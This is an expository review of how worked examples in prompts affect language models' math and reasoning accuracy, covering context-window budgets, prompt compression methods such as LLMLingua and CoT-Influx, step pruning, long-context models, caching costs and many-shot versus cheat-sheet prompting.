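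The answer-only examples did not mention longitude either, so the lack of a hint cannot explain the drop to 2.5%. The population figures probably led GPT-4 to misread what the names stood for. The content of the steps mattered a great deal here because GPT-4 had to work out from the examples what to calculate. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a perfectly trained model, examples with steps do at least as well as answer-only examples on average across tasks, but they can still do worse on a particular task, as they did here.

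The results with invalid examples may still fit the Bayesian account. A strict Bayesian reasoner would eventually infer that the task was to write invalid solutions, but eight examples may be too few. Suppose such text is so rare in training that the odds of this being the task start at 1 to a million and triple with each example. After eight examples they are still about 1 to 152, and they don't exceed 1 to 1 until the thirteenth. Invalid steps should then do more harm in prompts with more examples. In a 2026 test by Chung and colleagues, mismatched solutions made almost no difference at 16 examples but lowered accuracy at 128.

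### What the theory leaves out

The theorem has no term for harm from a long prompt. Its upper bound on the prompting error always falls as n grows, but this doesn't show that more examples always help. Hu and colleagues define the pretraining error for a particular prompt, and that error could rise if the model handles long prompts badly. Their full result also requires each training document to contain more examples than the prompt does, so it does not guarantee that hundreds of worked solutions will help if the model rarely saw so many together in training.

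The theory also leaves out copying. It assumes that examples affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tasks, so once one task has nearly all the probability, the choice of examples makes no difference. A real model can reuse a number or a line of working from an example that looks like the new question, which helps if the two problems have the same solution and hurts if they only look alike.

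Finally, the theorem sets no limit on n, but a real prompt has to fit in the context window. If λ is 0.1, making the first term a thousand times smaller takes 70 examples. The tennis-ball problem with its steps is about 70 tokens long, so 70 examples of that length would take about 4,900 tokens. That is more than a 4,096-token window can hold, even before adding the question and answer.

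## The 4,096-token window and attempts to fit more in (2023–2024)

Meta released the Llama 2 models in July 2023 with a context window of 4,096 tokens. Researchers could download the models and run as many tests as they liked. Some tried to make better use of a window of this size by choosing examples more carefully, and others by cutting text from the examples.

### How many examples fit

The number of worked examples that fit in a prompt is

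k = ⌊(W − q − r) / e⌋

Here W is the context window, q is the length of the new question, r is the room left for the reply and e is the average length of an example, all in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding down, since a prompt should not include only part of an example. The table applies the formula to a 4,096-token window and a 100-token question.

| Type of example | Tokens per example (e) | Room for the reply (r) | Examples that fit (k) |
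|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, with solutions by GPT-4 | 177 | 400 | 20 |
| The same | 177 | 1,000 | 16 |
| The eight by Wei and colleagues | 82 | 400 | 43 |
| Nine-step solutions | 296 | 400 | 12 |

These lengths come from real prompts. The twenty examples that Huang and colleagues retrieved for each question averaged 3,535 tokens in total, while the eight by Wei and colleagues totaled 655. The nine-step solutions come from an eight-example prompt of 2,366 tokens. The formula still matters for today's much larger windows, since a million-token window would hold only about 55 reasoning traces of 17,740 tokens each.

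The formula uses averages. When each question gets its own examples, some prompts are much longer than others, so a number of examples that fits on average can be too many for some questions. The examples also affect r, because models tend to write longer solutions when the example solutions are longer.

### Fewer, longer examples

The longer the examples are, the fewer fit in the window. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, tested whether longer examples are worth the space. They chose the eight GSM8K training problems whose solutions had the most steps, and compared them with eight random ones and with the eight examples by Wei and colleagues. All the prompts also included "Let's think step by step". The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test.

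| Eight examples | Average steps per example | text-davinci-002 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Wei and colleagues | 3.4 | 48.1% | 61.0% |
| Random | 2.8 | 49.7% | 60.4% |
| With the most steps | 9.0 | 55.4% | 66.6% |

The long examples scored 7.3 points higher than the hand-written set on one model and 5.6 points higher on the other, which is more than chance would explain. But the prompt with long examples contained 72 reasoning steps, against about 27 in the hand-written one, so the total number of steps might have mattered more than how they were divided into examples. Fu and colleagues therefore compared two prompts with 72 steps each. The one with eight nine-step examples scored 58.5%, and the one with 24 three-step examples scored 51%.

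The two prompts are probably about the same length. Eight short examples of this kind take up roughly 690 tokens, so 24 would need about 2,070, and the eight long ones take up 2,366. This comparison is the most direct evidence from the period on how to use a fixed number of tokens, and it favours fewer, longer examples. But it used only 200 problems, and a gap of 15 could be due to chance. A similar comparison on MathQA, a collection of word problems with less reliable solutions, also favoured the longer examples, by 42.5% to 37.5%.

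Length alone did not help. Fu and colleagues got 57% accuracy with the eight longest examples, which had 50% more text but only 59 steps. Accuracy was lower, at 51%, with eight examples whose 72 steps averaged 36 characters each instead of 74. Small models gained nothing. Flan-T5, which has 11 billion weights, scored 21.0% on GSM8K with both the long examples and the random ones.

Fu and colleagues also tried example retrieval, which scored 56.0% on the 200 GSM8K problems, between random examples (52.5%) and the long ones (58.5%). On MathQA, retrieval scored 69.5% and the long examples 42.5%. Many MathQA questions differed from a training question only in their numbers and objects, so the model could reuse the retrieved solution. Retrieval also needed more than 10,000 problems with written solutions to choose from, while the other methods needed eight.

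### Llama 2 with up to 20 examples

Huang and colleagues asked how much accuracy would rise if a model saw more worked examples. They collected about 9,700 problems from the GSM8K training set, MAWPS and AQuA, and had GPT-4 write the solutions in a standard format. GPT-4 also rewrote the problems in five ways, three that made them harder and two that made them easier.

They chose examples from this collection at random or with one of two retrieval methods. TopK turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picks the examples whose lists are closest to the new question's. BM25 picks examples that share words with the new question and gives rare words more weight. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the three sizes of Llama 2, all base models.

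| Prompt | Average tokens | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | 4.25% | 5.84% | 11.45% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | – | 1.74% | 12.28% | 21.91% |
| 8 examples by Wei and colleagues | 655 | 13.79% | 27.82% | 55.42% |
| 20 random examples | 3,380 | 12.51% | 22.21% | 53.07% |
| 20 examples chosen by TopK | 3,535 | 14.56% | 23.65% | 54.59% |
| 20 examples chosen by BM25 | 3,816 | 13.42% | 25.17% | 54.21% |

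While the instruction that had given GPT-3 most of the benefit helped Llama 2 much less, and lowered the smallest model's score, examples greatly improved the Llama 2 models' scores. But twenty retrieved examples beat the eight hand-written ones only on the 7B model, by about ten problems out of 1,319, and they used more than five times as many tokens. On the 13B model, they scored 4.17 points lower.

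A pilot study on the 7B model had looked more promising. Accuracy generally rose as Huang and colleagues added retrieved examples, reaching 13.87% with 12 examples and 15.08% with 16. It fell to 14.02% with 20, a drop they attributed to the prompt leaving too little room for the reply.

That explanation is doubtful. An average prompt of 3,535 tokens leaves about 560 for the question and reply, which is enough for most grade-school solutions. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the model with a 32,000-token window, which left plenty of room for replies, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount between 16 and 20 examples, from 12.81% to 11.37%. The original drop was only 14 problems and may be due to chance. Two of their tables also give different scores for 20 examples, 14.02% and 14.56%.

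In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, the 13B model also scored lower with 16 random examples (23.16%) than with the eight hand-written ones (27.82%). On the 7B model, the gap was about one point, no larger than the variation between random sets. Huang and colleagues concluded that adding examples at random does not help. But the two sets differed in source as well as number, and without a test of eight random examples, the result cannot show whether the extra eight helped or hurt.

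### Deleting predictable words

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shortens examples instead of choosing among them. It uses a small language model to find the predictable parts of a prompt, based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the small model can easily predict a word from the words before it, the large model should be able to do without that word.

LLMLingua first calculates the perplexity of each worked example and keeps those with the highest, up to about twice the target length. It then goes through the remaining text in segments of 100 tokens and deletes the most predictable tokens, taking into account what it has already deleted. It removes only a small share of the tokens in the instructions and the new question, because each usually contains something the model needs.

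Jiang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. Their full prompt consisted of the eight nine-step examples.

| Prompt | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight long examples | 2,366 | 78.85% |
| The same, compressed about 5 times | 446 | 79.08% |
| The same, compressed about 20 times | 117 | 77.33% |
| One long example, uncompressed | 422 | 77.10% |
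| Eight short examples | 691 | 74.9% |
| Instruction only | 11 | 48.75% |

Compression reduced accuracy almost not at all, even when only a twentieth of the prompt was left, but accuracy fell sharply at 25 to 30 times compression. One intact example did nearly as well as all eight, and about as well as the compressed prompts. Since this model needed very little from its examples, the test shows that compression preserved what one good example provides. It gives little evidence about whether the freed space is worth filling with more examples, which Jiang and colleagues did not try.

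The choice of what to delete still mattered. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the perplexity ranking with a random choice of examples or sentences, accuracy at about five-fold compression fell from 79.08% to 72.78%. Selective Context, an earlier method that deletes predictable phrases without accounting for what it has already deleted, scored 53.98%. Prompts shortened by GPT-4 scored 71.87%, apparently because GPT-4 left out reasoning steps.

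*Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer et al., 2026) describes a later version, LLMLingua-2, which trains a small model to select which tokens to keep.

### How CoT-Influx builds a prompt

Huang and colleagues considered perplexity a poor guide for mathematics, because a number or a line break can be predictable and still be essential. They built a system, CoT-Influx, that learns what to delete from its effect on the model's answers. For each new question it works as follows:

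1. It retrieves a few dozen candidates with TopK. Together these can be about twice as long as the context window.
2. BERT-Large, a small language model for analysing text, converts each candidate into lists of numbers. A very small neural network reads these and decides which candidates to keep.
3. A second small network goes through the surviving examples and decides which tokens to keep.
4. A simple program repairs the format by restoring any missing line breaks, question and answer labels, and stock phrases such as "The answer is".
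5. The system adds a set of fixed, hand-written examples and the new question, and sends the result to Llama 2.

Huang and colleagues illustrate pruning with a candidate example about Jason's aquarium, where the number of fish doubles daily and Jason sometimes removes some. After pruning, part of the problem reads "He every day the number of fish doubles." Pruning keeps most of the numbers and calculations but removes words such as "the" and "his aquarium."

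GPT-4's solution to this problem is also wrong. It never subtracts the fish that Jason removes, and its doubling should lead to a different total, but it still ends with the correct answer, 207. Given Wang and colleagues' experiments with invalid steps, a few such examples may do little harm.

### Training the pruner

The two small networks make up the pruner, which has to learn which deletions help. Developers usually train a neural network by calculating gradients, the rates at which the error changes as each weight changes, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. They cannot calculate the pruner's gradients from Llama 2's error, because the pruner makes yes-or-no decisions about text. A tiny change in one of its weights normally leaves every decision the same, and when a decision does change, a whole word or example appears or disappears at once. The text must also pass through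 a tokenizer, which splits it into tokens, and that step has no gradient either.

Huang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. The pruner assigns each example and token a probability of being kept, then uses those probabilities to decide at random which to keep. Llama 2 answers the question with the resulting prompt, and the training program calculates a reward. The higher the reward, the more the program raises the probability of the decisions that led to it. This step uses gradients only for the pruner's probabilities, and Llama 2's weights never change.

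The reward is

R = (1 / (1 + L) + A) × (t / T)^w

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Llama 2's loss with this prompt, which is lower when the model predicts the solution better |
| A | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −0.1 if missing format or key words lead to an irrelevant reply |
| t | Number of tokens in the prompt |
| T | Target number of tokens, set at 2,048 |
| w | 1 if the prompt is shorter than the target, −1 if it is longer |

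If L is 1 and the answer is correct, the first factor is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A prompt of 2,048 tokens then scores 1.5, while a prompt half or twice that length scores 0.75. The length factor prevents the pruner from keeping everything. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 32.22% to 29.72%, a larger drop than when they removed either of the other two terms.

Llama 2 got difficult questions wrong with any prompt, so the reward gave no way to tell good deletions from bad ones. Huang and colleagues therefore trained only on questions that GPT-4 had rated 1 or 2 out of 10 for difficulty, and repeated each question five or ten times with different deletions. They added the fixed examples because the pruner's early decisions were random and often produced useless prompts. These examples stayed in the prompt after training. Training took three hours on one graphics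 processor.

### What CoT-Influx achieved

The table compares CoT-Influx on GSM8K with the eight hand-written examples and with versions of it that lack one part of the system or use different candidate examples.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples by Wei and colleagues | 13.79% | 27.82% | 55.42% |
| CoT-Influx | 15.85% | 32.22% | 59.59% |
| CoT-Influx, dropping whole examples only | 15.69% | 31.08% | 57.77% |
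| CoT-Influx, dropping tokens only | 12.05% | 25.32% | 49.36% |
| CoT-Influx, without the rewritten problems | 14.94% | 30.55% | 57.70% |
| CoT-Influx, with GSM8K's human-written solutions | 14.18% | 29.64% | 56.71% |

CoT-Influx gained 2.06 points over the eight examples on the 7B model, 4.40 on the 13B and 4.17 on the 70B. The 7B model's gain amounts to 27 problems and could be chance, but the other two are probably real. Accuracy peaked at 40 candidates on the 7B model and 48 on the 13B, and was lower with 64. Huang and colleagues report the scores at these peaks, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

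The method also helped on four easier sets of word problems, where the 13B model averaged 69.26%, compared with 64.68% with the eight examples and 59.12% with 20 retrieved examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less than a point on GSM8K, rising from 72.55% to 73.31%. Huang and colleagues also reported that the 70B model with CoT-Influx beat GPT-3.5, but they compared it with a published score of 57.1%, well below what GPT-3.5 Turbo scored in their own tests.

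Dropping whole examples produced most of the improvement. Adding the token pruner gained another 0.16 to 1.82 points, but using it alone gave worse results than leaving the eight examples unpruned. On the 70B model, dropping examples shortened the average prompt from 8,752 tokens to 2,261, and dropping tokens removed only another 216, slightly more than the length of one example.

### Two very different scores for LLMLingua

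Huang and colleagues also used LLMLingua to compress 40 retrieved examples to 2,048 tokens. The 7B, 13B and 70B models did poorly, scoring 5.38%, 8.34% and 22.74%. The two smaller models barely beat their scores with no examples. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 49.96%, although Jiang and colleagues had reported 77% to 79% with a slightly earlier version of that model.

The garbling of the compressed text is a more likely cause of the gap than the amount of compression. The amount cannot explain it, because forty retrieved examples average about 7,070 tokens in total, so Huang and colleagues compressed them about 3.5 times, much less than the 5 to 20 times in the original tests. In a sample that they print, an example about arcade tickets begins "Dave won11ets the and5 a be", and most of the labels that separate questions from answers are gone. A base model tends to continue garbled text with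 more of the same, and the grading program may then find no answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about as well as Jiang and colleagues had found with no examples, which suggests that the compressed examples were nearly useless to it too.

The comparison also favoured CoT-Influx because Huang and colleagues repaired the format of its prompts after pruning and added intact hand-written examples to each one. They do not describe doing either for LLMLingua. They also ran LLMLingua on many retrieved examples, whereas Jiang and colleagues had compressed eight carefully chosen long ones. The low scores show that LLMLingua can ruin a prompt of many retrieved examples, but they do not refute its good results on a small, well-chosen set.

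### Removing steps from examples

Later research mostly tried to shorten the model's replies by removing whole reasoning steps. *Pruning the Unsurprising* (2025) argues that LLMLingua and similar methods suit ordinary text but ignore the logical structure of a chain of thought. Cutting an adjective rarely matters, but the next line can be impossible to follow without the intermediate result it depends on.

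In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues looked for steps that worked examples could do without. They wrote examples that all followed the same sequence of steps. For each step in turn, they removed it from every example, had the model solve a few dozen practice questions, and measured the perplexity of its solutions. They treated the step whose removal left perplexity lowest as the least important, deleted it, and repeated the process. In another version they merged that step into a neighbouring one, so that "40 − 4 = 36" and "36 × 3/4 = 27" became "(40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27".

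The table gives accuracy on 500 linear equations when they cut the examples from seven steps to four without merging.

| Model | No examples | 7 steps | 4 steps, chosen by perplexity | 4 steps, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.4% | 82.0% | 72.6% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.6% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 84.6% |
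| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

Four of the five models lost less than a point or improved slightly, and their replies became at least about a third shorter. Llama 3 8B lost nearly ten points, so a step that one model can skip may be necessary for another. Three of the models barely needed the examples, since they solved at least 99% of the equations without any.

Converting numbers between bases was harder, and the examples mattered more. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.4% without examples and 95.6% with 12-step examples. Cutting the examples to nine steps lowered its accuracy by less than a point, but cutting them to six lowered it to 89.2%. Merging raised the six-step score to 90.6% for Llama and from 93.0% to 96.6% for GPT-4o mini.

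*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also reports that pruning unnecessary steps shortens reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy, but cautions that accuracy may fall on very complex tasks. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) applied the same idea to a model's own working and reduced the context used for reasoning by 85%, though scores fell by an average of 8.76%.

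### More examples or better ones?

Huang and colleagues presented CoT-Influx as a way to benefit from more worked examples. Their main table lists 48 "input" examples, but its pruner drops most of them before they reach Llama 2.

They do not report how many survive on average in the paper or its appendix. In the one case they print in full, the pruner keeps three of eight candidates. For the 70B model, the token counts suggest an average of roughly 12, since its 48 examples averaged 182 tokens each and 2,261 tokens were left after the first stage. The number would be somewhat higher if the pruner preferred short examples.

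The fixed examples make it harder to tell how many examples the final prompt held. The commands in *CoT Influx*, the code repository published by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, retrieve 32 candidates for the 7B and 70B models and 24 for the 13B, then add 16 fixed examples for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest. The advertised 40 to 48 examples therefore seem to include the fixed ones. With eight fixed examples, the 70B model's prompt would have held roughly 16 to 20 examples, depending on whether the token counts already include the fixed ones. The appendix lists 16 fixed examples for this model too, which would allow a total of up to about 28. Twenty whole examples fit into the window without pruning, so the final prompt may well have held no more examples than the retrieval prompts it beat.

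The rise in accuracy with more candidates is also weaker evidence than it seems that more examples help. The pruner's target was 2,048 tokens whether it started with 24 candidates or 48, so additional candidates widened its choice without giving it more space. When Huang and colleagues raised the target to 3,072 tokens, the 13B model scored 31.08%, slightly less than the 32.22% it had scored with the smaller target.

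The quality of the solutions also mattered. When the pruner chose from GSM8K's human-written solutions, it beat the eight hand-written examples by only 0.39, 1.82 and 1.29 points on the three models, gains that could be due to chance. So GPT-4's solutions and rewritten problems account for more than half of the improvement on every model. Huang and colleagues chose the type of rewritten problem for each model by comparing accuracy on 100 problems.

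The best evidence that more examples help comes from the harder MATH test, where 20 retrieved examples beat eight fixed ones on all three models, by 1.4 points on the 7B, 2.0 on the 13B and 0.4 on the 70B. CoT-Influx added less than a point to any of these scores. But the retrieved examples again differed from the fixed ones in content as well as number, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using more examples.

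The results support selecting examples and writing better solutions much more than adding examples. A direct test would have kept the eight hand-written examples in every prompt and added the same number of other examples, chosen either at random or by the pruner. Comparing the random version with the original eight would show the effect of extra examples alone, and comparing it with the pruner's version would show what selection adds.

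### The same test with longer windows

If the window had been the main obstacle, enlarging it should have helped. Huang and colleagues first tried this on a version of Llama 2 7B whose window had been extended to 32,000 tokens by position interpolation, which rescales the numbers marking each token's place in the text. The last row of the table shows the original model with CoT-Influx, which pruned the candidate examples until they fit in its window.

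| Examples or candidates | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.87% | 15.08% | 14.02% | – | – | – | – |
| 32,000-token version | 11.37% | 12.81% | 11.37% | 11.83% | 11.83% | 11.52% | 11.30% |
| Original model with CoT-Influx | – | – | – | 14.33% | 15.09% | 15.85% | 15.77% |

The stretched model did no better with 40 examples than with 12. It also scored about two points lower than the original on the same prompts, so stretching the window had probably damaged the model, and the experiment was not a fair test of what a longer window can do.

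Huang and colleagues also tested two models that supported long inputs without this modification, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 32,000-token window and Yi-6B with a 200,000-token window. They gave Mistral up to 80 retrieved examples and Yi up to 160. Even the 160 examples took up less than 30,000 tokens, about a seventh of Yi's window. Accuracy did not rise consistently with the number of examples on either model. CoT-Influx improved accuracy by 2.7 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Yi, while reducing input tokens by an average of 72.9% and 86.4%, respectively.

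## Longer windows and hundreds of examples (2024–2026)

### From 4,096 tokens to a million

In July 2024, a year after Llama 2, Meta released Llama 3.1 with a context window of 131,072 tokens (128K), 32 times the size of Llama 2's. Google's Gemini 1.5 already had a larger window. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists an input limit of 1 million tokens for Gemini 1.5 and every later model in its comparison.

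Other developers took longer to reach that length. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, an older page of documentation, lists a 200,000-token window for Claude, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* lists 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.2. Long prompts also became cheaper. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a 900,000-token prompt costs the same per token as a 9,000-token prompt on those two models.

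By late 2026, several leading models had windows of about a million tokens, more than 240 times the size of Llama 2's.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 1,000,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | up to 1,000,000 | 64,000 |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Context windows*, and those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also lists a separate input limit of 922,000 tokens. The source for Gemini 3.7 Flash is its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Gemini 4 Argon's prompt, reasoning and reply share one window. The model could therefore write a million tokens only after a very short prompt.

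Output limits rose too. Gemini 1.5 could write about 8,000 tokens in one response, less than half the average Claude Opus 4.5 used on an AIME problem in its long reasoning mode. Gemini 2.5 raised the limit to about 64,000.

### How many examples fit now

The next table applies the budget formula used for Llama 2 to the larger windows. It assumes a 100-token question and reserves 400 tokens for the reply in the smallest window, 32,768 in the middle one and 128,000 in the largest.

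| Type of example | Tokens per example | 4,096 window | 131,072 window | 1,000,000 window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight by Wei and colleagues | 82 | 43 | 1,197 | 10,632 |
| Nine-step solutions | 296 | 12 | 331 | 2,945 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces with answers | 6,893 | 0 | 14 | 126 |

The context window now barely limits the number of worked examples when their solutions are short. A million tokens could hold more examples of the shortest kind than there are problems in GSM8K's training set (7,500).

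Reasoning traces can be so long that only a few fit in a prompt. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used its traces as worked examples for AIME problems. The average trace was 6,142 tokens long, and the answer after it added another 751. The longest trace was 13,813 tokens, and only seven of that length would fit in the 131,072-token window.

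The switch from written solutions to reasoning traces thus offset most of the growth in the context window. Llama 3.1 has room for about 14 R1 traces, only slightly more than the 12 nine-step solutions that fit in Llama 2. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested with at most about 32,000 tokens of context, so three average examples would have left roughly 11,000 tokens for the question, the model's own trace and its answer. Their proposed method used one example per question to keep the prompt from growing too long.

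### The memory a long prompt needs

A long prompt also takes up memory on the graphics processor that runs the model. In each layer, a transformer computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate how relevant each earlier token is and the values to take information from the relevant ones. The software keeps the keys and values in memory because it would otherwise have to compute them again for every new token.

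Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, each a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. The total per token is

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

A full window of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 16 GiB of memory, slightly more than the model's weights at the same precision. One R1 trace with its answer takes about 0.84 GiB.

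Context windows grew partly because models began storing less per token. Llama 2 7B stored 32 keys and 32 values in each layer, which took 512 KiB per token, or 2 GiB for its 4,096-token window. With the same design, a 131,072-token window would have needed 64 GiB.

Reading a long prompt takes more computation too. In a standard transformer, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a prompt 32 times as long involves about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

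### What prompt caching saves

If the same worked examples come before every question, their keys and values are the same each time. With prompt caching, the provider stores these after the first request and reuses them, so the model doesn't have to process the examples again. This works only if the start of the prompt is identical in every request, which is usually not the case with example retrieval because it puts different examples before each question.

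The discounts for reusing cached input are large. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of ordinary input, $12.50 per million to store tokens in the cache and $1 per million to reuse them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for ordinary input and $0.20 for reuse.

Suppose a researcher puts 100,000 tokens of worked examples before each of 1,000 questions. Without caching, those 100 million tokens of examples would cost $1,000 on GPT-6 Astra. With caching, storing the examples once would cost $1.25 and reusing them 999 times would cost about $100. On Claude Fable 5.2, caching would cut the cost from $800 to about $20, plus the charge for storing the examples. On GPT-6 Astra, input and cache prices double for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens.

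Cached examples still take up room in the window, and the model still has to refer back to them for every token it writes. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) measured the effect on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model had to work out whether logical expressions such as "not (True and False)" are true, and all the prompts used caching.

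| Examples in the prompt | Average input tokens | Average output tokens | Input cost for the test | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,277 | 153 | $0.06 | 158 seconds |
| 150 | 23,921 | 144 | $1.20 | 288 seconds |

The test took 82% longer with the 150 examples, even though the replies were slightly shorter. Honda and colleagues think this is probably because the model has to refer back to the long cached text. They add that providers often delete a cache after a short time unless the customer pays to keep it.

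### Where hundreds of examples help

Hundreds of examples make a model much more accurate on some tasks, which makes their cost matter less. The clearest cases are in classification, where the model sorts each text into one of a fixed set of categories. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on such tasks often keeps rising with hundreds of examples.

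In classification, examples can give the model information it has no other way to get. If a bank sorts customer messages into 77 categories, eight examples leave at least 69 categories without one. The boundaries between categories also depend partly on the bank's own conventions, which the model can't infer from general knowledge. In school mathematics, the rules are the same everywhere, and the model's training data already covered them.

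Classification examples are usually short as well. Honda and colleagues note that 1,000 examples from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, take up only about 45,000 tokens. Six R1 traces with their answers take up nearly as many.

Some reasoning tasks also benefit from more examples. To find them, Honda and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 few-shot and many-shot prompts on several reasoning tests, including MATH-500, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. The full set of 100 or 150 examples beat eight examples by more than one percentage point on only eight tasks, all from BIG-Bench Hard. In one of them the model names the shape drawn by a piece of graphics code, and in another it judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

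On these eight tasks, average accuracy rose from 87.1% with eight examples to 91.0% with the full set. Honda and colleagues had picked the tasks because many examples helped in a trial run, so the gain does not represent reasoning tasks in general. On some tasks, accuracy dropped suddenly at an intermediate number of examples, with no visible cause in the list of examples.

In these long prompts, accuracy was still noticeably higher when each example included a short explanation than when it gave only the answer. GPT-4.1 had written the explanations after seeing each question and its correct answer, using three human-written explanations as a pattern.

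When a prompt with 150 examples improves accuracy, only some of the examples may have contributed. According to Honda and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of influential examples could match the full many-shot prompt. Wan and colleagues then tried to produce more such examples, so they did not dismiss long prompts. Still, their finding means that a curve of accuracy against the number of examples can be misleading. If a few examples account for most of the gain, a larger random set may score higher mainly because it is more likely to include them. The selection methods tried on Llama 2 relied on the same possibility.

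### Eight examples or 400 in mathematics

Neither MATH-500 nor GSM8K showed a large enough gain from many examples to qualify. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell on these tests, and on a set of graduate-level science questions, when it was given hundreds of examples. Honda and colleagues had not expected this, so they repeated the test on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) had studied an earlier version of that model in the original paper on many-shot prompting, but that version was no longer available. The table shows the math results for the later version. In the last row, a written summary replaces most of the examples.

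| Prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 86.3% | 94.5% |
| 400 examples | 82.3% | 95.1% |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 88.0% | 94.5% |

These differences are small for the size of the tests. The usual source of examples, the MATH training set, was unavailable because of a copyright dispute, so the researchers split MATH-500 into 400 examples and 100 test problems. On 100 problems, a drop of four points is four problems, and the standard error of a score near 85% is about 3.6 points. The researchers averaged three runs, but this helps only partly. On GSM8K, they used 500 test questions, so the gain of 0.6 points is three questions.

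Another weakness of the GSM8K result is that all 400 examples came from MATH-500, whose competition problems are harder than grade-school word problems and quite unlike them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how hundreds of well-matched examples would affect performance.

The 392 extra examples brought no clear benefit on either test. A model that already solves 94.5% of GSM8K has little left to gain, but the MATH-500 score could have risen by another 13.7 points. Honda and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the mathematics thoroughly in training and that a few examples were enough for them to apply it. They point out that GPT-4.1 often solved types of problem that a handful of examples could not have covered.

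Formatting explains some of GPT-4.1's decline. The instructions told the model to end its response with the word "Answer" and the final answer. It broke this format more often after a many-shot prompt than after a few-shot one, even though the many-shot prompt demonstrated the format hundreds of times. The researchers suspect that the long input distracted the model from the required format. GPT-4.1 may therefore have lost some points on problems it solved correctly.

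### A cheat sheet in place of the examples

Honda and colleagues wanted to keep the benefit of many examples without the long prompt. They gave GPT-4.1 the full set once and told it to prepare a cheat sheet for a test on similar questions, where it wouldn't be able to see the examples. They instructed it to identify the examples that were hardest for it, write specific points that would help with them, and leave out anything easy. For each test question, the prompt contained only the cheat sheet, two examples to show the format, and the question.

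The next table gives average accuracy on the eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The retrieved examples are those whose meaning was closest to the question.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 retrieved examples | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet kept about three quarters of the gain from the full set, using about a twentieth of the tokens. Retrieval did nearly as well, but it requires a search for every question. The cheat sheet is written once per task and can stay in the cache.

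The result also suggests that the examples mainly conveyed a few general rules, since a page of notes can replace most of them. An example that helped because it closely resembled the new question would be much harder to summarise. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the cheat sheets written by GPT-4.1, its results also improved similarly on most tasks.

A person can also read a cheat sheet and correct it. One task asked which person or thing a pronoun referred to, and the right answer was sometimes that the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-4.1 kept using common sense to choose a person or thing anyway. The researchers found a passage in the cheat sheet that encouraged this, removed it and added an instruction against doing so, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. The cause would have been far harder to find in a prompt with 150 examples.

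In mathematics, extra examples gave little benefit for the cheat sheet to preserve. On MATH-500, the cheat sheet beat the eight-example prompt by 1.7 points. It beat the 400-example prompt by 5.7 points, which is a reason to prefer the shorter prompt even if the difference is partly chance.

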